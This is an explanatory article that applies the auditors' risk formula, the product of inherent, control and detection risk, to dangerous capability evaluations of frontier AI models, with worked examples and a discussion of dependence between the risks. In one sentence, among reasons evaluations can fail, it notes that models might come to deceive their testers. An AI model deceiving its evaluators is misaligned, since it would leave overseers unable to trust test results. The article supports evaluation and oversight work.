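# Using the audit risk model to state the risk that remains after dangerous capability evaluations

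## What are dangerous capability evaluations and the audit risk model?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon or attack computer networks. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, run these tests before release and use the results to decide who may use a model and under what restrictions.

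The audit risk model is a formula that financial auditors use to plan audits. It expresses the chance of approving seriously wrong accounts as the product of three chances: that a serious error arises, that the company's own checks let it through, and that the auditor then misses it.

AI evaluators and auditors who find nothing must still say how likely it is that they missed something. Auditors have a formula for this, but using it for AI is only a proposal. Accounting standards contain the formula, and papers on AI assurance borrow parts of it, but no frontier developer appears to have published a figure for remaining risk that uses all three of its parts.

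### Testing a model against a threshold

Evaluations test a model against a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which a developer treats a capability as hazardous. Developers mostly write these thresholds in words. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy known kinds of weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

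OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

None of these definitions includes a score, so someone has to judge whether the test results show that a model has crossed the threshold. A lot of evidence went into that judgment for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Biologists and chemists probed the model as an attacker might. In one uplift trial, a test of how much better people do with the model than without it, seven chemists with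 doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. An automated RNA design task included scores from 57 human participants for comparison.

The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' pairs beat all three plant disease specialists' pairs, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, because it was weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors. The company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for its earlier models.

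That conclusion is a clean result, meaning an evaluation outcome that shows no hazard above the threshold. It is a judgement based on mixed evidence, and outsiders can find it hard to say what would have changed it. Five months later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the documentation for the model two versions later, agreed that the new model did not reach CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This matters for estimating the probability of a missed hazard, because a miss is well defined only if the threshold is. Thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated ones for novel chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research.

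### What a clean result decides

When deciding whether to release a model, developers in 2026 weigh the evaluation result together with their safeguards, the measures that stop people from using a capability for harm. Anthropic found Mythos 5 below CB-2, but still put new classifiers (automated filters) on Fable 5, the version for general use, to block frontier biology research, and planned to give only vetted users access to the model's full abilities in biology. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the company held its below-threshold judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards. General access to the November version again depends on cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's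 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The outcome was the opposite for OpenAI's Astra model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It tightened security and paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet the new requirements. By September 3, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and it released the model that day with stronger protections around both public and internal use.

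So crossing a threshold did not stop the release, and the safeguards stayed in place even after a clean result. A clean result matters most when the developer relies on it to go without some protection. Anthropic makes a similar point in its June document, which explains that it may analyse a threshold in less detail if it already has the measures needed to keep the risk low.

METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests frontier models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in five or one in a hundred. A formula for remaining risk is meant to remove that ambiguity.

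### Presence is easier to show than absence

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, we know it can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show that it can't do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, because better tools, further training or a cleverer way of using the model might turn failure into success. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in a published benchmark. When other researchers gave it better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt and all of them with several.

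Similarly, OpenAI concedes in a September 9 note on its alignment evaluations that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. These evaluations test how a model chooses to behave rather than what it is able to do.

A clean result can still be evidence of safety, although Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing to elicit a capability proves nothing about the upper limit of what a model can do. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test would find the capability if the model had it. A clean result is decent evidence if the test would find the capability nine times in ten, but weak evidence if it would find it only one time in ten, because a clean result would then be likely either way. Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle assess misuse risk if they were better than attackers at eliciting a model's capabilities, though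 they doubt that current evaluations come close.

The AI field has no agreed way to state that miss rate and combine it with everything else a developer knows. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that outside auditors of AI companies are taking on more and more responsibility although no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Financial auditors have had written standards for decades, and those standards contain a formula.

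### What an auditor does

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Suppose a company reports $10 million in unpaid customer bills, but $2 million of them are fictitious. The difference between the reported figure and the correct one is a misstatement. Under the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the statements. The $2 million misstatement would probably be material, unlike a $20 error.

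Two sets of checks could catch the fictitious bills before they mislead the public. The first is internal control, which is the company's own checks, such as a rule that the clerk who records a sale may not also approve it. The second is the auditor's substantive tests, which look for misstatements in the figures themselves. Some of these are analytical procedures, such as checking whether unpaid bills have grown much faster than sales. Others are tests of details, in which the auditor checks individual items, for instance by writing to customers to ask whether they owe the money. If the auditor finds nothing material, they issue a clean opinion, which is a report stating without reservations that the financial statements are fair.

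A clean opinion offers what IFAC calls reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

The current American definitions of the risks are in *AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the financial statements are materially misstated. The components of audit risk apply to one assertion at a time. An assertion is a single claim within the accounts, such as the claim that the unpaid bills are real.

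Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an assertion to a material misstatement, from error or fraud, before the auditor considers any related controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's internal control will not prevent or detect such a misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will not detect a material misstatement that exists. All three definitions include misstatements that would be material only in combination with others.

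Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company and exist independently of the audit, so the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can change detection risk by choosing which tests to run, when to run them and how many items to cover. The basic planning rule in AS 1101 is therefore that the higher the risk that the accounts are wrong, the lower detection risk has to be. The standard describes audit risk as a "function" of the other risks but does not specify which function.

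### The formula and a worked example

For the multiplication one has to turn to an appendix of the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk that the auditor is willing to accept, IR is inherent risk, and CR is control risk. AP is the risk that analytical procedures and other relevant substantive tests miss a misstatement, given that it occurred and internal control did not detect it. TD is the risk that the test of details also misses it, given that all the earlier checks did. Each factor after IR is conditional on the ones before it.

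AP and TD together make up detection risk (DR). The auditor misses the misstatement only if the analytical procedures miss it and the test of details then misses it too, which has probability AP × TD. Replacing AP × TD with DR gives the three-part formula that textbooks usually use: AR = IR × CR × DR.

Auditors run the formula backwards. They do not use it to find out how much risk is left at the end. They fix the answer they want and solve for the amount of testing they need:

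TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In the standard's example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, so AR is 0.05. Inherent risk is at its maximum, 1.0. The auditor believes that the company's controls would catch a material misstatement about half the time, so CR is 0.50, and that the analytical procedures would miss one 30% of the time, so AP is 0.30. Dividing 0.05 by 1.0 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 0.15, gives 0.33. The auditor can therefore choose a sample small enough to have a one-in-three chance of missing the misstatement. Detection risk is then 0.30 × 0.33, or about 0.10, and multiplying it by the inherent risk of 1.0 and the control risk of 0.50 gives the 5% audit risk.

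A one-in-three miss rate sounds alarming for a test whose purpose is to find errors. It is tolerable only because of what the auditor believes about the other safeguards. The PCAOB tabulates how the allowable figure changes with those beliefs, holding audit risk at 5% and inherent risk at 1.0:

| Control risk | AP = 10% | AP = 30% | AP = 50% | AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no test needed | no test needed | no test needed | 50% |
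| 30% | no test needed | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | no test needed | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

An auditor who aims for a 5% risk and relies only on a test needs one that misses no more than one time in twenty. An auditor with enough confidence in the controls and the analytical work may be able to skip the test and still meet the same 5% target. The difference comes entirely from two numbers that each auditor sets by judgment, one for the controls and one for the analytical work.

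### How literally auditors take it

The PCAOB states in the appendix that the model is not meant as a formula covering every factor that may influence the individual risks, but that some auditors find it useful for planning. IFAC also makes a mathematical model optional and lets auditors express their assessments as percentages or in words. It describes risk assessment as a matter of professional judgment "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement".

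A footnote to the appendix makes a larger concession, which is that the formula assumes nonsampling risk is negligible. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion because they looked at only some of the items. Nonsampling risk covers wrong conclusions reached for any other reason. The standard's example is an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in the company's books. These requests cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded, however many the auditor sends. The PCAOB thinks that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible in an audit. Anyone who applies the formula to AI testing makes the same assumption, and the GPT-4 Turbo result is a reason to doubt that it holds there.

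The 5% figure also has no special authority. Leslie (1984) observed in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* that it seemed to have become a standard, although it was apparently meant only as an illustration. The PCAOB warns auditors that risk levels from sampling in other fields are not necessarily right for auditing, where many interrelated tests bear on one conclusion. Likewise, a risk level from auditing is not necessarily right for dangerous capability evaluations.

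### Where inherent risk came in

An earlier version of the formula left out its first factor, inherent risk. In that version, which Leslie traces from an older American pronouncement, SAP 54, to Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39 (SAS 39), the remaining risk was the product of control risk, analytical review risk and the risk in the test of details. According to a footnote, inherent risk was left out because it was "difficult and potentially costly to quantify". The model therefore implicitly set it at one, as if a material error were certain to arise without controls. SAS 39 treated this as conservative, since experience suggested that the true figure was much lower.

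SAS 47 then made inherent risk a separate factor. Auditors who thought evaluating it wasn't worth the effort could still set it at the maximum, as the PCAOB's example does. For auditors who set it lower, the change reduced the amount of testing, sometimes drastically. Leslie gives the example of an audit in which control risk is 0.30, analytical review risk is 0.40 and the risk in the test of details is 0.25. Under SAS 39, the product of these risks is 0.03. Including an inherent risk of 0.25 lowers the product to 0.0075. An auditor who was content with 0.03 could now drop the test of details, because 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40 is already 0.03.

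Leslie thought a cut of that size was unjustified, and objected more broadly to simply multiplying the risks together. Some members of the professional task force on the subject worried, more practically, that auditors competing hard for clients could always assume a low inherent risk when they wanted to do less work. An AI developer racing to release a model could do the same by assuming at the outset that the hazard is probably absent.

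## What would inherent, control and detection risk mean for a frontier model?

A developer must say which event its inherent risk number describes before anyone can tell whether the number is too low. In accounting, the event is a wrong figure in a document. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, so the audit terms need new definitions, each of which must name something that is either true or false of the model.

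In the obvious translation, inherent risk is the probability that the model's capability exceeds its threshold. Control risk is the probability that the safeguards would fail to stop someone from using the capability, given that the model has it. Detection risk is the probability that the evaluation misses the capability, given that the model has it and the safeguards would fail. The safeguards' failure is hypothetical because, at the time of the estimate, the model may not be public and its safeguards may not have faced a serious attack.

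### A false claim or a harm

An auditor tries to avoid endorsing a false statement. The corresponding statement for AI is the developer's claim that "this model lacks the capability". But people who worry about dangerous capabilities mostly worry about the attacks those capabilities make possible. So the formula could describe the risk of a false claim or the risk of a harm, and control risk means something different in each case.

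If the target is the false claim, the controls are whatever the developer does to catch its own mistake before publishing, such as having a second team repeat the tests. An outside evaluator then does the detecting. A filter that blocks questions about viruses isn't a control in this case, because it does nothing to make the claim true. If the target is harm, the filter is a control, since it can prevent an attack even when the developer is wrong about what the model can do.

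| | Financial audit | Target: false claim | Target: harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | An error arises in the accounts | The model exceeds the threshold, which makes the claim false | The model exceeds the threshold |
| Control risk | The company's own checks leave the error in place | The developer's own checks leave the claim in place | The safeguards would not stop people from using the capability |
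| Detection risk | The auditor misses the error | The outside evaluator misses the capability | The evaluation misses the capability |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve AI companies' safety policies, similarly distinguishes "inability arguments", that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, from "control arguments", that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has them.

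The false claim is closer to what auditors do, and it is easier to check because it requires no forecast of what attackers will try. But harm fits the decisions that developers make. OpenAI released Astra after concluding that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, so that conclusion didn't settle whether to release it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that capability assessments measure what a model can do and cannot express risk on their own.

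The two targets are easy to mix up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating system cards as the counterpart of financial statements, and safety and security measures as the counterpart of internal controls. But a system card is a set of claims, and most safety measures reduce harm rather than errors in those claims. The comparison works for a claim about a whole product, such as "attackers can't get serious help from this service", because a broken filter would make that claim false. It doesn't work for a claim like Anthropic's that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, because switching off every filter wouldn't change whether that claim is true.

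### A safeguard leaves the capability in place

If a bookkeeper at the company with $2 million in fictitious bills notices and deletes them in December, the accounts are right when the auditor arrives in February, and there is no error left to miss. The main mismatch between the two fields is that a working safeguard blocks some uses of a model but leaves it just as capable as before.

As a result, control risk is harder to estimate for a model than for a company's accounts. A filter has to hold against every attacker who tries, for as long as the model is available. Brundage and colleagues point out that a small change to the product, such as a looser filter setting or a new tool, can alter how easily people misuse it. They also note that a thief who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can run it without the developer's filters. An estimate of control risk therefore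 has to specify a time period, a version of the product and an assumed level of effort by the attacker. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in use, similarly limits estimates of misuse to the effort and version tested.

A working safeguard can also make a model harder to evaluate. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics and found that filters outside the model silently blocked responses at rates of up to 78.6%. An evaluator who tests through such filters may see no dangerous responses and still learn little about the model itself. This is a reason to test "helpful-only" versions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

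A company's controls also operate before the audit, whereas an AI developer often chooses its safeguards after seeing the evaluation. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers commit in advance to "if-then" pairs, where a certain level of risk triggers a required level of protection. If the evaluation misses the capability, that protection isn't triggered. Control risk therefore has to be assessed for the safeguards that would be running after a clean result, which may be weaker than the ones the developer would have added after an alarming one. The gap isn't always large, since Anthropic added biology filters to Fable 5 even though it found the model to be below the threshold.

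A few measures, such as filtering training data, do work like the bookkeeper. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), traces a model's knowledge of weapons to material in its training data. A developer who successfully removed that material would remove at least part of the capability. It is simplest to count this filtering under inherent risk, because the developer does it while making the model, before anyone evaluates it.

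### The threshold and the pathway

The capability threshold corresponds to materiality, since it separates the capabilities that matter for the decision from those that don't. Auditors measure misstatements in money, so they can add up several small errors and compare the total with a limit. But evaluators have no such unit for capabilities, so they can't add a little skill at finding software flaws to a little skill at moving through a network, although the two together might be enough for an attack.

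The limits are also vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate, and found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If two reasonable people could disagree about whether a model exceeds its threshold, they could also disagree about whether a clean result was a miss. Detection risk would then have no definite value.

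In R-BED, materiality instead means the significance of an AI system's purpose, exposure and possible consequences, judged before any testing. It determines which claims to test and how thoroughly, so it is closer to audit planning than to a pass/fail threshold.

Auditors apply the formula to one assertion, or claim, at a time because a company may be careful with its cash but not with its inventory. For a frontier model, an assertion corresponds to one threat pathway. A developer's filters may be good at stopping people who misuse the public chatbot but useless against someone who has stolen the weights. A single control risk for the whole model would average over situations that have little in common.

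Gomez, Buick and colleagues illustrate how to draw up a pathway in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They start with the broad risk that outsiders use a model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, and map the routes to such an attack. They then break one route into steps and mark where the developer could intervene, for example by identifying the capability, restricting the model's outputs, or detecting and responding to misuse once the model is in use.

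Brundage and colleagues would object to assessing only one pathway. They warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company, for example if the best-known product is under control but a riskier internal version is not. Financial auditors face the same difficulty and have to combine their work on many assertions into one opinion. The figure for a single pathway is still usable, as long as nobody presents it as the risk from the model or the company.

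### A hypothetical example

In this hypothetical example, a developer is about to offer a model to the public. The risk being assessed is that an outsider with an ordinary account will use the model to break into a water company's control network in the first year after release. This is a risk of harm, rather than the risk that a claim is false.

Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model exceeds the relevant threshold, so IR is 0.30. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the safeguards running after a clean result would fail against a determined outsider, so CR is 0.50. If both of these things are true, the evaluation has a 20% chance of missing the capability, so DR is 0.20. The product is:

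0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.03

This 3% is the probability, judged before the evaluation, that the model has the capability, the safeguards on this pathway would fail, and the evaluation misses the capability. In 1,000 releases like this one, the model would have the capability in 300. The safeguards would also fail in 150 of those, and the evaluation would miss the capability in 30 of those 150.

The 3% is not the probability that someone attacks the water company, because the formula has no factor for whether anyone tries. It is also not the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean result, which requires a further calculation.

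The formula also treats the remaining 120 releases, in which the safeguards would fail but the evaluation finds the capability, as dealt with. This assumes the developer responds by delaying the release or strengthening the safeguards. An auditor can refuse to issue a clean opinion if the company won't correct a material error, but an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability may have no such power. If the developer releases the model unchanged, the chance of a usable dangerous capability is still 15%.

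The figure is higher if the target is the false claim. In another 150 of the 1,000 releases, the model has the capability but the safeguards would hold. If the evaluation also misses one in five of these, 30 more models wrongly get a clean result, making 60 in total, or 6%. If the developer also has an internal review that catches half of its false claims, the figure falls back to 3%. This is now the probability of a different event, so two developers could both publish "3%" and mean different things.

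### How published work uses the terms

Writers on AI often use "residual risk", usually without a term for detection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses it for risks that a developer cannot fully design out of a system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines it as the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. On that definition, the residual risk in the hypothetical example would be 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%, and the quality of the evaluation would not affect it.

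Srivastava gives the most careful definitions. In R-BED, inherent risk is the potential for harm on a given pathway before counting any controls. Residual risk is what remains in a specific configuration after counting only tested controls. A strong control lowers the residual risk but doesn't change the inherent classification, so a developer can't reclassify a dangerous system as harmless by pointing to its filters. Auditors draw the same boundary between inherent and control risk. But R-BED's inherent risk describes how severe the harm could be, so it can't go directly into the audit formula as a probability like 0.30.

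R-BED also contains a formula that looks much like the auditors'. For harm that begins with a technical failure, Srivastava multiplies the probability of the failure, the probability that it leads to harm despite the controls, and the average severity of that harm. The formula has severity in place of the auditors' detection risk, so the product is an expected loss, in dollars or hours of outage, rather than the probability of a miss. To deal with weak tests, R-BED instead requires evaluators to report residual risk as an upper bound or say explicitly that they can't give one. Srivastava says none of the framework has been empirically validated.

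Proposals for internal audit, a team inside a company that checks its risk management and reports to the board, come closer to including detection. Gomez and colleagues would send auditors wherever residual risk is highest, after considering inherent risk and how well the controls work. Their sample list of risks gives a score of 15 to catastrophic cyber misuse and 10 to the possibility that a dangerous capability evaluation "fails to identify material capability". The list therefore treats a missed capability as a separate risk instead of a factor that multiplies each hazard. This helps draw attention to a weakness that could affect every hazard. But a faulty evaluation does no damage if the model has no dangerous capability to miss, and a separate score doesn't reflect that.

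An internal auditor would also classify the evaluation differently. In Gomez and colleagues' example, the evaluation is one of the company's control points, so a bad evaluation adds to control risk. Detection risk is then the chance that the internal auditor fails to notice that the evaluation was bad. Anyone using the audit terms for AI has to say whose opinion is at stake, because the same bad evaluation is control risk for one person and detection risk for another. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, lists reasons why an evaluation might be bad. The developer may never test for some capabilities, laboratory results may not carry over to the real world, and the people running the tests may have built the model and want to release it. Models might also come to deceive their testers. For now, few developers seem to have an internal audit function that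 could catch these problems. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for internal audit, although the scores cover only what companies promise in their published frameworks.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside auditors, which correspond roughly to detection risk. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. They could miss capabilities that only sophisticated methods would reveal. At the highest level, they monitor the company continuously and could catch deliberate deception. The levels rank audits by how much confidence they justify but don't express that confidence as a probability, so the 0.20 in the example can't come from them.

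FUSE goes furthest in avoiding a single number. Jin and colleagues divide dangerous capability into knowledge, defence and harm. They measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and defence by having an automated attacker press the model over several turns of conversation. Harm is how useful the model's answers would be to a malicious user when it complies, and is reported with how often the model withholds such answers. Knowledge looks like inherent risk and defence looks like control risk. The results give some reason to keep the three measures separate, since models with similar knowledge differed a lot in defence, and models with strong defences gave answers that were no less usable when they did comply.

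Jin and colleagues object that adding the scores would be meaningless because they have different units, and they are right about their own scores. The audit formula avoids this problem because all its inputs are probabilities, but someone would first have to convert a knowledge score into the probability that a model exceeds a threshold. FUSE doesn't provide a way to do that. Its automated judge also scored models higher than human experts did, by 23.8 points on defence and 18.4 points on harm on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models.

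The rules for independent audits under the EU's Digital Services Act define audit risk as the risk of an incorrect opinion or conclusion about a company's compliance, "considering detection risks, inherent risks and control risks". The definition includes no instruction to multiply the three risks. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a paper on these audits, inherent risk under the rules includes the nature, design and use of the service and the context in which it operates.

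These rules now cover ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function will have to undergo independent audits. An auditor may therefore soon have to consider inherent, control and detection risk for an OpenAI service. However, the audit will assess whether OpenAI complies with the Act, not whether its models can help someone attack a water company.

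No published dangerous capability evaluation appears to have used the full product of inherent, control and detection risk. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (June 2026) calls for auditors to quantify the risk attached to each thing they check, but leaves to future work what AI auditing can take from established fields such as finance.

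## Does multiplying the three risks give the right number?

Multiplying the three risks gives the exact probability that all three failures happen together, provided that each risk is estimated given the earlier failures. That condition is easy to break in practice. People usually want to know the probability that a model is dangerous given that its evaluation found no danger, and even a correct product is not that probability.

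### Why the multiplication is exact

Let A stand for "the model has the capability", B for "the safeguards would fail" and C for "the evaluation misses the capability". According to the chain rule of probability,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule follows from counting. With the release counts from the water company example, the product is 300/1,000 × 150/300 × 30/150. The 300s and the 150s cancel, which leaves 30/1,000, or 3%. This holds however closely the failures are connected. If weak safeguards and weak evaluations tend to go together, the 30 out of 150 already includes that effect.

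Two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Independence would let the developer replace "the chance that the safeguards fail, given that the model has the capability" with "the chance that the safeguards fail". So independence matters when people estimate the factors separately, but multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't require it.

The chain rule makes the product correct when each risk is assessed conditional on the earlier failures, but auditors themselves have confused this condition with independence. The PCAOB makes its two testing risks conditional in this way, but two paragraphs later it calls the factors "independent risks". *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008), a dissertation that reviews decades of research on the formula, treats independence as a basic assumption of the multiplication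 and wrongly concludes that conditional assessments contradict that assumption.

### Where separate estimates go wrong

The critics still had a valid concern that auditors might fill in the factors one at a time and forget the conditions. According to Prinsloo, the accounting researchers Cushing and Loebbecke argued in 1983 that a company's controls affect all the other factors. A culture of honesty makes errors and fraud less likely to arise, so inherent risk depends on controls. Analytical procedures often compare this year's figures with past trends, which only helps if the past figures were right and nobody could doctor the current ones. The risk in those procedures therefore depends on controls too, and Cushing and Loebbecke thought the same was true of tests of details. An auditor who ignored these links could face a much higher risk than the product of the factors.

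In 1991, Morton and Felix gave management's integrity as an example of something that affects inherent, control and detection risk at once. For an AI developer, an ordinary gap in knowledge could have the same effect. If the company's security specialists don't know about some way of attacking a control network, they probably won't block it or test for it.

Leslie thought auditors could deal with part of the problem by sorting controls by when they act. Preventive controls stop an error from arising, so Leslie assessed them together with inherent risk. Detective controls catch an error that has already arisen, and only these went into the separate control factor. Leslie also denied that poor controls automatically mean high inherent risk. A financial institution that left its customers' securities lying on tables would soon lose them, but a manufacturer of concrete supports weighing at least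 two tons each doesn't need armed guards to prevent theft.

The same distinction applies to AI. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a preventive control, which is another reason to count it under inherent risk. Filtering the finished model's answers is closer to a detective control.

Waller, whose 1993 study Prinsloo also describes, objected that the official definition of control risk includes both prevention and detection. Control risk therefore has no clear place in the sequence, because prevention comes before an error and detection comes after. Waller added that auditors can't set aside what they know. Inherent risk is defined as how likely an error would be without the company's controls, and an auditor who has already seen those controls will struggle to estimate that.

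This can lead people to count a low inherent risk twice. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, suspected that many auditors already allowed for low inherent risk when they assessed a company's controls. If they then multiplied by a separate inherent risk below one, they would count it again. In the water company example, suppose the staff say there is a 15% chance both that the model has the capability and that the safeguards would fail. A manager who mistakes this 15% for control risk and multiplies it by the inherent risk of 0.30 and the detection risk of 0.20 gets 0.9% instead of 3%.

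### What auditors do in practice

Waller looked for dependence between inherent risk and control risk in the working papers of KPMG Peat Marwick, an accounting firm that required its auditors to record both for each assertion. The data included about 5,000 risk assessments from 215 audits, for customers' unpaid bills, inventory and bills the company owed to suppliers. Waller expected the two risks to be associated, but found no significant association. This is weak evidence of independence, because the auditors had set control risk at its maximum in most cases, probably to save work, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the variables hardly varies. The auditors also typically gave every assertion for an account the same value, so the 5,000 assessments contained less information than 5,000 separate judgments would.

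Experiments avoid some of these problems. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases, which varied in four inherent risk factors and in the results of tests on the controls. Inherent risk factors and control factors each affected the auditors' assessments of both inherent risk and control risk, and the two assessments tended to rise together. Messier and Austen concluded that auditors are aware that the two risks are dependent and allow for it.

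Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *The Audit Risk Model*, had experienced auditors assess the component risks and then built statistical models to explain each assessment. Adding the auditor's earlier assessments after all the other variables explained a lot more of the variation, which suggests that auditors do base each assessment on the ones before it.

The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) uses two firms to explain why this is right. The firms have identical controls, but one is inherently riskier. An auditor who looks only at the controls will give both firms the same control risk, but it should be higher at the riskier firm, where the controls have more errors to catch. For example, if the controls have a 90% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% when one error arises and 27% when three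 do. The same could happen with a model's safeguards if the model has three ways into a network instead of one.

Both experiments are evidence that auditors link their assessments in roughly the way the formula requires. However, the researchers compared the assessments with one another, not with a known true risk, so the auditors may have made the link too strong or too weak. AI evaluators also have much less experience to draw on than the auditors in these studies.

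### A common cause

If everyone knows what kind of model they are dealing with, they can estimate each risk for that kind and multiply the estimates. The danger of getting the wrong number this way is greatest when they don't know, and the kind of model affects all three risks.

Suppose a developer is unsure whether its training data included a large collection of technical manuals for industrial control systems, and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If the manuals were included, the model is more likely to have the capability. The safeguards are more likely to fail, because the developer designed the filters with ordinary hacking in mind. The evaluation is also more likely to miss the capability, because it contains few tasks about industrial systems. The three failures are otherwise independent. The numbers here are new ones, chosen to make the effect easy to see:

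| | IR | CR | DR | Chance of all three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals included | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| Manuals not included | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.162 |

If the developer asks each of three teams for one number, the teams may report the averages, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.075. But the true chance of all three failures is the average of 0.320 and 0.004, which is 0.162, more than twice as high.

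The chain rule still holds, but the teams have given it the wrong inputs. If the model has the capability, the chance that the manuals were included rises from 50% to 83%, so control risk given the capability is 0.70, not 0.50. If the safeguards would also fail, the chance that the manuals were included rises to 95%, and detection risk becomes 0.77. Multiplying 0.30, 0.70 and 0.77 gives the correct figure, 0.162.

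The developer should ask its teams conditional questions. It should ask the evaluation team, "If the model can do this and the filters would fail to stop it, how likely is it that our tests missed it?" rather than "How often do our tests miss things?" The teams may then think of reasons, such as the manuals, why all three things could go wrong together.

Dependence between the risks can also make the product too high. An evaluator who tests through hidden filters, like those that Jin and colleagues found, would probably miss more when the filters are strong and less when they are weak. The evaluation would then work best when the safeguards fail, so multiplying by an average detection risk would overstate the danger.

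Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for aligning AI systems with seven conditions that might make such techniques fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. The comparison leaves out evaluations, which Dung and Mai think could be a promising extra layer because they differ so much from the techniques in the paper. It therefore doesn't show how often evaluations and safeguards fail together.

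A developer who knows nothing about the dependence can still work out the best and worst cases, which mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds. If the separate probabilities of the failures are a, b and c, then

max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ P(all three failures) ≤ min(a, b, c)

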